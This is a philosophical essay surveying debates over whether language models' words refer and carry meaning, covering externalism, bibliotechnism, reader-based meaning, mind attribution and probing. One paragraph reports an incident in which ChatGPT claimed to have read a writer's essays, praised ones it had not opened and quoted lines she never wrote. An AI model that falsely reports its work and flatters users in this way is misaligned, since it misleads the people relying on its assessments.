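Inheriting a word's meaning may also require an intention. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke's chain was never purely causal, because Kripke thought that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses an example to explain why. Suppose you name your dog after Fidel Castro. A causal chain now runs from the Cuban leader to every later use of the dog's name, yet those uses refer to the dog because you meant to start a new use of the name instead of continuing the old one.

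Ostertag adds that a word's history doesn't single out one referent. Every sample of H₂O that shaped the use of "water" also contained oxygen, so history alone can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. This is a good objection to the claim that history creates reference, but a weaker one to the claim that a model borrows it. Whatever fixed what words refer to for human speakers did so before models existed, and a model that joined the chain could rely on it just as Luke does. The harder obstacle is the intention to defer to earlier use. Ostertag accepts that if models could have that intention, or if reference didn't require it, their words could in principle refer.

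Koch argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a model doesn't need the intention that, in Kripke's account, ensures a speaker continues an existing practice. People need that intention because they are free to use words differently. Developers build a model to keep using words as its training text does, so Koch argues that the model's design ensures it continues the practice. Mitchell Green had objected that models don't learn or use words as people do. Koch replies that the claim is about what developers built the model to do, and that it holds however much the mechanism differs from a person's.

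*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay replying to Koch, denies that training continues any practice. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which anyone could do without caring what Kant meant. But a count of "and" keeps no information about Kant, whereas a model that predicts text about Kant well has to keep much of what people say about him. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. It proposes instead that a model's names refer because the developers intended to build something that gives true answers, much as a thermostat's display indicates the temperature.

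Green's own, simpler proposal is that any person or machine that produces a string in a way that is sensitive to its grammar has used real words with their usual meanings. Koch objects that this too requires an intention. An English speaker who coughs and makes a sound just like "go" hasn't said the word. That example doesn't obviously undermine Green's proposal, though, since her knowledge of grammar had nothing to do with the cough.

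### "Democracy", "here" and "the milk"

Externalism works best for names and words for natural kinds. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that these are a narrow class. The chain for "Peano" starts with Peano, but "democracy" and "love" have no comparable starting point. Baggio and Murphy think that such words lead back to concepts in people's minds. Other words depend on the speaker's situation or thoughts. "Here" usually means the place where the speaker is, and "us" means a group the speaker has in mind. Baggio and Murphy see no place that a model's "here" could pick out, and they deny that a model can have a group in mind.

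The warning about the boiling milk raises the same difficulty. The history of the word "milk" may connect it to milk in general. But no training text mentions the pan on your stove, so that history can't make "the milk" refer to the milk in that pan.

Baggio and Murphy also object more generally that people's minds determine how words refer in the first place. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. It could be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event can be both skilful and not skilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that the sentences describe the hunt as people conceive of it. On their view, tracing words back to events in the world won't explain how both sentences can be true. An externalist could answer that there were two chases.

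They still want to be able to check what models write. If "Peano" refers to nobody in a model's biography of Peano, then nothing in the biography is false, which would be absurd and, in scientific work, dangerous. They therefore say that a model's text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it, although neither the model nor its words refer. This gives the reader almost everything that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, it has written a false sentence about Peano, and the sentence is about him only because of how people use his name.

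### Photocopiers and random words

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Such a technology passes on what people have found out but has no ideas of its own. The writer Ted Chiang similarly compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling the text that follows them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop the strongest form of this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and name it bibliotechnism. Bibliotechnism is the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

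If that is so, a model's words can have only derived meaning, the kind a text has because of someone else's meaningful use of words. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did. The name on the copy refers to Shakespeare even if nobody supervises the copying, as when a page blows into a faulty photocopier and sets it off.

But a model, unlike a photocopier, writes new sentences. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) identifies the same difficulty, which is that a reader can interpret a model's output as easily as a book, but only the book had a human author. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through a series of simpler devices and reach the following verdicts.

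| Device | How it produces text | Do its words have derived meaning? | Do its sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Copies whole pages | Yes | Yes |
| Single-word sampler | Copies words one at a time, picked at random from the training text | Yes | No |
| Name swapper | Takes a sentence and replaces the names in it | Yes | Yes |
| Two- or three-word sampler | Picks each word by looking only at the one or two before it | Yes | Short phrases perhaps, longer sentences probably not |
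| Modern model | Picks each token by looking at a long stretch of text | Yes | Yes |

The single-word sampler copies each word, so its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. Nearly all of its strings are gibberish. Very rarely, it will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, which Lederman and Mahowald compare to wind blowing sand into the shape of a sentence. The words in that string have inherited their meanings without the "glue" that holds them together.

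The name swapper does pass meaning on. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it means something because the device reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that someone wrote.

A sampler that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one is a borderline case. Suppose it produces "Shakespeare wrote plays". It picked "wrote" because that word often follows "Shakespeare", and "plays" because that word often follows "wrote". It didn't use the word "Shakespeare" when it picked "plays", so it could have picked "memoirs" or "code" on the same basis.

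The glue can't just be grammar. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical, and it means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand it in line with the conventions of English. A sentence in the sand can be intelligible in this sense without meaning anything. What matters is whether the device produces intelligible text *because* people wrote intelligible text. They suggest two rough checks:

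- If the training text were intelligible, would the device reliably produce intelligible text?
- If the training text were gibberish, would it produce gibberish?

A single-word sampler passes only the second check. A modern model passes both, so its new sentences have derived meaning, even when they are false. If a model gives Shakespeare's birth year as 2023, its answer is wrong but still intelligible.

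The argument doesn't depend on how the device works inside. Baggio and Murphy object that a model handles tokens such as "lessness", which have no history of use because nobody has ever used them as words. Lederman and Mahowald would answer that a photocopier copies words even though it responds only to ink. Even a sampler that worked letter by letter would count as producing words if its letters formed real words reliably enough. For the same reason, derived meaning doesn't require understanding. Even if Titus is right that a model tracks only the placement of words, its sentences could still have meaning.

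The word "reliably" is the weak point, because language models improved gradually from samplers that looked at two words to systems that write whole reports, and Lederman and Mahowald give no threshold at which the sentences started to mean something. They describe the checks as rough, and as neither necessary nor sufficient. Perhaps derived meaning comes in degrees, though it is hard to say how the same English sentence could be only partly meaningful when a weaker model produces it.

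### Marion Starlight

After defending bibliotechnism, Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for it. They prompted GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it that way, so the model had no reference to copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Koch's account doesn't solve it, because there is no earlier practice for the model to continue.

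The example is unclear because most of those facts also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If a person had written the text, we could ask whom they had in mind. But GPT-4 had not written any real name, and another sample from the same probabilities might have continued with a detail that fitted only Saint-Just. A bibliotechnist could say that "Marion Starlight" is just short for a description made of old words and refers to whoever fits that description best.

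Their second test avoids this. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before. Lederman and Mahowald inferred from other experiments that models could do this. The ability is an ordinary one, since a model that writes a program has to name its functions and variables, and programmers who later work on it use the same names.

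This is different from picking up a new name that someone else has introduced. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested whether models that process images would adopt made-up names for objects. They often did, most readily for unfamiliar objects and least readily for objects that already had an ordinary name. The models learned these names from the prompt, so they could have borrowed the reference as well.

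If a model's new names do refer, the bibliotechnist must find someone whose intentions make them refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, the people who built it, the person who wrote the prompt and the person who reads the result. They reject the first three. They think the reader is the bibliotechnist's best hope, but they also think that on existing versions of this answer, too many things would have meaning, such as a frog's croak that sounds like "rain".

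Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences helps connect a model's internal states to the world. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and they conjecture that such models could manage the naming tasks well enough. Grindrod agrees, and adds that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training made all the difference. "Marginal" described this stage better in 2024 than it does now that developers rely on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, but the point about models that lack this training still stands.

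A model's words might get their meaning from its developers, if they have a general intention about everything it writes. A thermometer's maker has such an intention about its readings, which is why a very precise reading can refer to a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a case in which two teams build the same model, one to make a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be strange if the same text, with the same invented name, meant something only when it came from the first team's copy.

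A defender of *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* might accept that result. Stone and Stojnić (2026) raise a better objection in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. The people who design a railway station's automatic signs, or a program that turns weather data into a forecast, decide which words will express which information. The maker of a thermometer likewise decides in advance which reading goes with which temperature. But nobody at OpenAI decided how ChatGPT would express anything in particular, and no developer has a rule that links "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre.

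The prompter presumably intended the invented name to refer to the person the text describes, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that this intention isn't what makes it refer. They imagine feeding a model prompts from a random source, such as a single-word sampler, and one of these happens to match the prompt about Robespierre word for word. They judge that the name in the model's answer would still refer to him, although nobody intended anything by the prompt.

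That judgement is hard to reconcile with their claim that a sentence the sampler produces by a fluke means nothing. If so, the prompt wasn't a request, and nobody asked the model for a name. A bibliotechnist who thinks that meaning comes from people therefore has little reason to share the intuition that the answer refers to anyone, which makes this rejection the least secure of the three.

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who says that most of a model's text has derived meaning but that new names like "Marion Starlight" refer to nothing. This is easy to accept for a guessing game about the French Revolution, but harder for the picture. If the model writes that Zib is to the left of Tor, anyone can check the claim by looking at the picture, which is hard to explain if "Zib" and "Tor" don't refer. The solution they explore at greatest length credits the model with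 beliefs and intentions of its own, which would mean giving up bibliotechnism.

### Taking part in a practice

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been using the wrong theories. Coelho Mollo and Millière started from theories of how a state of mind comes to be about something. But the question is about words, and there are separate theories of how a use of a word gets its meaning. Some of these require much less of the user, because the language already exists. Grindrod also wants to show that a model itself uses words meaningfully, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. This is a stronger claim than that its words have derived meaning.

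The philosopher Gareth Evans held that each name belongs to a practice, in which information circulates among the people who use the name. Some are "producers", who deal with the thing named directly and can add to the information. The rest are "consumers", who only store the information and use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and nobody thinks this stops us from referring to him. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. They have clearly stored the information, since they can answer questions about a name and rephrase the answers. Even early models with no further training could often tell that in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", the names stand for a person, a place and an organisation.

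The sceptic is right that models depend on people who have actually met Barbara, and Grindrod is happy to call the models parasitic on human speakers. However, Evans himself thought that even a consumer must intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because that intention settles which Barbara the speaker is talking about. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts could settle which Barbara is meant, such as how the conversation continues.

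Grindrod also uses Ruth Garrett Millikan's theory, on which a word is a bit like a tool that people keep copying because it works for both speaker and hearer. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history of copying, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. But what the word does for people must help explain why it appeared on this occasion. An ant trail that happens to look like a word fails this condition. A modern model's output meets it because the model has learned in great detail when people use the word and so, indirectly, what they use it for. A sampler that looks only at the previous word has learned too little about this for its output to meet the condition.

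Novel reference is a problem for the first of these theories. If models were only consumers, they couldn't introduce a name that anyone else could use. But a model that draws a picture or writes a program has the result in its context, and can inspect it and correct what it said about it. By Evans's standard, the model looks like a producer in these cases. That would explain how "Zib" gets its reference, but it would mean giving up the neat division in which people supply all the connections to the world and models only use them. It wouldn't explain how the model refers to Robespierre, whom it knows only from what people have written. Grindrod doesn't claim to have a full theory, and leaves open how words like "that" refer, because the usual explanations appeal to the speaker's intention, or to pointing, tone of voice and what people can see around them.

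Stone and Stojnić think no new theory is necessary, because linguistic meaning never depended on intentions as closely as philosophers have assumed. In one of their examples, a doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that the patient there should receive her medication in two hours. The watch has stopped and the patients have swapped rooms, so the nurse gives the medication to the wrong woman at the wrong time. The nurse can still fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because the conventions of English determined what he said, even though it differed from what he had in mind.

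The example shows that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend, but not that they can have meaning without any intentions behind them, since the doctor did intend to tell the nurse something in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have even their literal meaning, and that a language model can't plausibly have those intentions.

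## Does a model's output mean anything before someone reads it?

People seem to understand the output of language models, so if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that it is meaningless, they need to explain why it appears meaningful. They answer that readers supply the meaning, and other sceptics agree for different reasons. Mandelkern and Linzen take the opposite view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They hold that Luke's message about Peano means something definite whether or not anyone interprets it. On that view, a model's text might also mean something before anyone reads it.

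*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes meaning from communication. A model's output can have meaning because it combines words as people use them, but the model would need communicative intentions to communicate with those words. So nobody in this dispute has to claim that a model is telling its readers anything.

### Whose coherence?

In the 2021 paper that made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that people can't help reading a text in their own language as somebody's attempt to communicate, whoever or whatever produced it. They said that if whatever produced the text has no meaning to convey, the reader's sense of having understood it is an illusion. On this view, readers themselves supply the coherence they find in a model's text.

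The psychological half of this argument is surely right, but people read human writing with the same habits. Stone and Stojnić warn that the argument could easily lead to the conclusion that all meaning is in the eye of the beholder. In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and she gives a patient a test at four. She was wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to tell her that the sentence only seemed to mean something.

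They also point out that critics of chatbots rely on the output having meaning. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would, but it praised essays it had not opened and quoted lines she had never written. People call such output false, flattering or fabricated, and it couldn't be any of these if it were a string of letters without meaning.

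A sceptic can rephrase each complaint to be about the reader. Instead of saying "ChatGPT's statement was false", the sceptic can say that the text tends to give readers a false belief. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, which doesn't make it wrong. But the paraphrase doesn't explain why almost everyone who knows English would get the same false belief from the text. The obvious explanation is that English has conventions that don't depend on any one reader.

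### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that English has conventions, but they argue that somebody's intentions have to connect a particular string to them. Suppose Sita sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that what she said is false. If so, Sita's intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners had no good reason to interpret it that way.

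Many sentences can be read in more than one way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if no speaker intends one of these readings, there is no fact about which one the sentence expresses.

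They then extend the argument to every sentence. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and people could have adopted endlessly many conventions for using them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker has to be using one particular variety of English. The speaker doesn't have to choose it consciously. Sita has an implicit intention, in their sense, if her thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

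Slips of the tongue suggest that intentions matter less than this. When someone is about to speak, the concept she has in mind activates several related words in her memory, and the most active one comes out. A person who means to say "tennis racket" therefore sometimes says "tennis bat". Stone and Stojnić conclude that an utterance is a particular word because of which stored item the speaker's mind selected and the history that connects this item to other people's uses of the word.

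Sita's sentence is also false on Stone and Stojnić's account, because she selected the word for the animal. The example therefore can't show that intentions are necessary. But it does suggest that something in the producer has to distinguish the two kinds of bat, and a model might have that without having intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's output doesn't mean anything before someone reads it, because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But the vector is the same only when it enters the network. Later layers adjust it to fit the context, which affects what the model writes next. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two meanings of "racket" in this way.

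They also argue that a network cannot register that its input is language, because the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. But a network trained on proteins has different weights from one trained on English, and any knowledge of language would be in the weights. They add that a system that picks tokens partly at random can contradict itself from one answer to the next, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of expressing the same belief. This difference is real, but it is stronger evidence against a model having stable beliefs than against each answer meaning something.

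Finally, they ask how Sita would give someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers facts about the subway and puts them into words. They say a model has no memories about Jackson Heights, only statistics about which tokens follow which. That claim is about the inside of the network, so it needs experiments to support it.

### Two ways around intentions

Semantic externalists reply that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the community that wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people borrow meanings this way but, like Kripke, hold that the borrower must intend to defer to earlier speakers.

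In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) try to do without that intention. They hold that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. In their example, a program named SmartCredit produces the output "Lucie is high risk", and the task is to explain why this is about Lucie. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of that vector, then on this theory a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The objection works against a simple version of the theory. But it again assumes that a name has one vector in every context, and a model with a customer's file in its prompt has other information to use.

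Conceptual role theory offers another way to argue that a model's output has meaning before anyone reads it. The theory is plausible for the word "and", since anyone prepared to infer a conjunction from its two component sentences, and each of those sentences from the conjunction, seems to mean *and*. A model may well follow this pattern, but so does an AND gate, a simple electrical component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if its parts can be true or false, and that a model's sentences cannot be. This reply defends their conclusion against conceptual role theory but gives no new support for it, because it assumes that the rest of their argument has succeeded.

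### Pretending that somebody wrote it

Suppose an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita will probably read it as a sentence and think of one kind of bat or the other, but if asked, she will agree that the trail doesn't really mean anything. When she read it, she was in effect pretending that a competent English speaker had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that depends on such a pretence "ersatz meaning", and they think a model's output has only this kind.

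The pretence can be very useful. Someone might ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it might output "A bat is a mammal and can fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. It still helps the reader to pretend that it means the animal, because the answer is then relevant and true. She can learn something this way even though nobody has told her anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how what she learns counts as knowledge.

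The comparison with the ant is weakest when Sita asks a follow-up question. The trail can't answer if she asks which kind of bat it means, but the chatbot will probably answer correctly and add some facts about echolocation. She can keep up the pretence that the chatbot means something for as long as she likes, and it will keep working. That continued success needs an explanation, which a trail that looks meaningful by chance does not.

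Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a photocopy of a book has more than ersatz meaning, because the machine preserves what the author meant. Lederman and Mahowald argued that a model's sentences inherit meaning in a similar way, since the model produces intelligible text because people wrote intelligible text. To test this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on these texts would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility.

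A photocopier would also fail this test. If a page of English* had the same letters as a page of *Silent Spring*, the photocopier would make identical copies of both. The copies would still differ in meaning, because people wrote the originals in different languages. The test shows that neither the photocopier nor the model detects meaning, but a machine can pass meaning on without detecting it. Also, English* speakers can understand texts in English*, so the thought experiment doesn't vary whether the training text is intelligible.

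### Meaning that the reader confers

One can also hold that the output really does have meaning and that this meaning depends on its readers. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. Cappelen and Dever adapt this for AI systems. They argue that users don't much care what SmartCredit knows but do care what they can learn from it, so the right interpretation of its output is the one that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge.

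On this theory, "bat" in the chatbot's answer means the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use nearly the same principle to choose which pretence to adopt, but say they don't see what motivates the stronger claim. Both sides would therefore interpret the sentence the same way, but they disagree about whether that interpretation is what the sentence means or only what it is useful to pretend it means.

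*ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* (2024) accepts an awkward consequence of the theory. The essay cites studies in which GPT-4 was surprisingly unreliable in certain situations, and argues that its output meant nothing because ascribing meaning to it didn't increase users' knowledge. But researchers had to know what GPT-4's answers meant to find out that it was unreliable, and a meaningless answer can't be wrong. The theory also seems to imply that a sentence from GPT-4 could be meaningless while the same sentence from a more accurate model means something. We don't treat people this way. A habitual liar can deceive people because his sentences mean the same as anyone else's.

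Lederman and Mahowald object that a reader-based theory counts too many things as meaningful. If the wind happens to form the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in the sand, a reader can understand them as easily as if a person had written them. Defenders of the theory need a reason to treat the two inscriptions differently that doesn't appeal to what the producer had in mind. Cappelen and Dever could perhaps answer that wind is such an unreliable source of information that a general policy of reading sand wouldn't increase anyone's knowledge.

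That answer fails for a frog that croaks only when rain is coming and whose croak sounds like "rain". A listener who treats the croak as an English word will learn as much from it as from a decent forecast, but the frog hasn't produced an English word. Its croak is a sign of rain, as dark clouds are, and people can learn from clouds without supposing that clouds mean anything in English. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives another example. The American politician Daniel Webster interpreted the Old Man in the Mountain, a rock formation that looked like a face, as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity.

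We can better exclude these cases by looking at their history. For Stone and Stojnić, marks that a wave leaves on a beach aren't words, because nothing in the process that made them goes back to people's use of words. The frog's croak has no such history either, but a model's output does, since the model learned its words from people who used them. This distinguishes the model from the wind without mentioning anyone's intentions. It also leaves much less for readers to do, since they may help settle which of its existing meanings "bat" has in an unclear answer but don't need to give the word those meanings.

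Cappelen and Dever have since moved away from modest claims about machines. In 2025 they defended what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has beliefs and desires and means what it says.

### Programs and proofs that nobody has read

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives readers their role on different grounds. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words have meaning through their use in shared activities, which he called language games. Robert Brandom added that to assert something is to take on a commitment, which other people can challenge and whose consequences they keep track of, rather as one keeps score in a game. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a model, only the person keeps score. The communication is "asymmetric" in three respects:

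- Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows from it.
- Its standing depends entirely on whether people take it up.

An output has no standing until somebody reads it, and even a reader who rejects it gives it at least the standing of a rejected move. Fenoglio holds that this is just as true of more capable models, though their capability makes it easier to forget.

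The claim about accountability describes current practice well. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the customer complains to the bank. But who is accountable for a text has little to do with whether the text means anything. An employer may have to answer for an employee's email, and nobody concludes that the email was meaningless.

The other two claims are easier to test now that models do work nobody watches. Suppose that one night a model writes a program to move a company's files to a new server, and the harness runs it. Another model writes a proof, and a proof checker, a program that compares each step with fixed rules, accepts it. (AI systems now produce serious mathematics, some of it in a form that a computer can check.) Nobody reads either text until morning. By then the files have moved, as the program's text specified. If the proof has no errors, it had none before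 anyone read it. A mathematician who reads it in the morning finds out that it is correct, and it would be odd to say that her reading makes it correct.

A defender of Fenoglio can reply that people had already done the important part. They designed the programming language and the checker's rules, wrote the definition of a prime number that the proof uses, and decided which tests the program had to pass. Fenoglio makes a similar reply about the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposal for systems that build an internal model of the world and keep only the details relevant to their task. He argues that the designer decides what counts as relevant and fixes it in the system's objective. He also argues that when groups of models develop conventions among themselves in experiments, those conventions count as norms only because people oversee and evaluate the models at some stage.

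This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. If it is enough that people set the standards beforehand, then a model's proof can be correct before anyone reads it. The remaining claim is that there would be no correct proofs if people had no practice of proving things. That is plausible, but it is just as true of a proof that a mathematician writes and leaves in a drawer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead respond that the program only has effects, just as a key can open a lock without meaning anything. They could add that the checker compares strings with rules without any understanding of primes. Even if they are right about both, the proof still uses definitions that people wrote to talk about prime numbers. If it is about prime numbers for that reason, it has derived meaning before anyone reads it, whatever the model intended.

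### Could evidence ever show that a model takes part?

Fenoglio considers experiments in which models predict their own behaviour or report on their own internal states. He argues that no such result could show that a model takes part in a language game, because "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." The criterion is that a participant must occupy a position in which others can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences of losing their trust.

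Behaviour often can't refute a claim about who holds a position, so this alone doesn't make such a claim suspicious. For example, you find out whether someone is on a jury by checking the court's records, not by testing how well she weighs evidence. Evidence about institutions could likewise show whether an AI system had come to occupy the kind of position Fenoglio describes. He leaves open whether future institutions might create one.

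This criterion works well for questions of responsibility. A company can't escape blame by showing that its chatbot reasons well, because reasoning well doesn't make the chatbot answerable to anyone. But Fenoglio also concludes that a model cannot understand, since understanding exists only within shared practices. The criterion works less well here, because an institution could grant or withdraw a position overnight without changing the model, and it would be strange if the model started to understand its output when a law came into force.

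People's words have also had meaning when the speakers lacked official standing. Courts in the slave states of the American South refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people, even though the white people's lawyers understood perfectly well what the testimony would have been. Fenoglio could reply, correctly, that enslaved people held one another to account whatever the courts did. But then standing doesn't have to come from official institutions, and he needs another reason to deny it to models that check and reject one another's work. People set the standards for this checking, but that is not obviously reason enough, because children also learn their standards from others. A child can later dispute those standards, and whether a model can do so in more than words depends partly on the model itself.

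### How readily people see a mind

Everyone in this debate can agree that people are quick to see minds in machines. ELIZA drew them into personal conversations just by matching patterns in what they typed and replying with suggestive questions. Douglas Hofstadter named this tendency the ELIZA effect. De Santis and Rizzi (2025) argue in *Noosemia* that today's models produce a new form of it, in which people attribute intentions and an inner life to a system when its fluent answer astonishes them and they can't see how it arrived at that answer. They draw on their own experiences and those of people they observed, and don't try to measure the effect.

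Surveys give some idea of how common such attributions are. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) discusses a 2024 study in which Colombatto and Fleming explained to participants what consciousness is, then asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero, which would include answers as low as 1%. In a 2025 Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Signs of adaptation, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, seemed to persuade them more than expressions of sympathy did. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

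Both surveys were about consciousness, so they give little direct evidence of whether people think a chatbot's words mean anything. People can also treat a machine as though it had a mind without believing that it has one. Shevlin compares this to the way readers talk about the motives of characters in a novel. In an older experiment, participants rated a computer's performance more generously when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper, though presumably few of them thought a low rating would hurt the computer's feelings.

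*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used brain responses to look more closely at whether people take a machine's words as intended. The participants, 59 native speakers of Mandarin, read short dialogues. In one, somebody says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and receives the reply, "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. They had written all the replies themselves in advance, so both groups read the same words. Each participant saw 40 replies that contradicted what came before, and afterwards classified those they judged not to fit.

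| Participants' explanation of the reply | When they thought a person wrote it | When they thought an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Each percentage is a share of all the contradictory replies that the group saw, 1,200 in one group and 1,160 in the other. The differences for irony and misunderstanding were statistically significant, and the difference for politeness narrowly missed significance.

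The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Ironic replies produced a larger response than literal ones at two stages. Researchers associate the early response with noticing that something doesn't fit. The difference at this stage was 0.50 microvolts when participants attributed the replies to a person and 0.21 when they attributed them to an AI. Researchers associate the later response with rejecting the literal meaning and working out a deliberate one, and the differences there were 0.62 and 0.35 microvolts. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a *partial* intentional stance toward AI.

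The classifications support this better than the brain responses do. In the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy had smaller late responses to irony, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that understanding took them less effort. So a small response could mean either that a person attributed less intention or that she attributed it easily. The answer "misunderstanding" is also ambiguous. A participant who chose it may have meant that the program had malfunctioned, or that the AI had tried to understand and failed, which would still treat it as having a mind.

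Even so, participants who saw no irony in an AI's reply could tell that "You ate so healthily" was literally praise, since they had to notice that it didn't fit the fried chicken. They understood the words without taking the contradiction as intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that these participants were pretending a competent speaker had written the reply, but nothing in the participants' answers requires that explanation.

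### What a tendency to project proves

How much should it count, then, if someone comes away from a conversation convinced that the model understood her? That depends on how likely she would have been to feel this way if it hadn't. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds after = odds before × p(conviction | it understands) / p(conviction | it does not)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a certain model understands. Suppose also that 90% of users would feel understood by a model that does, and 75% by one that doesn't (all three numbers are invented). Users are then only 1.2 times as likely to feel understood if the model understands, so learning that a user felt understood should raise your estimate only to about 23%. ELIZA is evidence that the share of users who feel understood by a program that doesn't understand is well above zero, even when the program is very simple.

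Commercial design probably raises it further. Shevlin notes that public access and training for conversation changed how people experienced the model behind the first ChatGPT, which was not a major advance in raw capability. Developers now build products with humanlike personas that reliably lead users to attribute minds to them. Such attributions can therefore become more common without any change in the abilities that might justify them. A label can also push judgements the other way. In the irony experiment, participants found less intention in the same words when they thought an AI had written them.

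None of this makes it less likely that a model understands. In the formula, a ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds, so someone who denies that a model understands because people are prone to attribute understanding also misjudges the evidence. People who see a face in a cliff also see faces in a crowd, where the faces are real, and they can confirm this by looking more closely. For a language model, looking more closely would mean examining what it can do and what its internal states represent.

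## Do models represent what a text is about, or only patterns in the text?

Researchers can record and change any number a language model computes, so it is easier to look inside one than inside a brain. Many have used this access to look for a world model, an internal representation of the situation a text describes that the system uses to produce its output. If Titus is right that language models track only where words appear in people's writing, researchers should not find one.

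### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers usually study this question with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. They might run a model on thousands of stories set in kitchens, record its activity at the end of each, and train a probe to tell from the recording whether the stove is on. If the probe is also right about new stories, the activity contains information about the stove.

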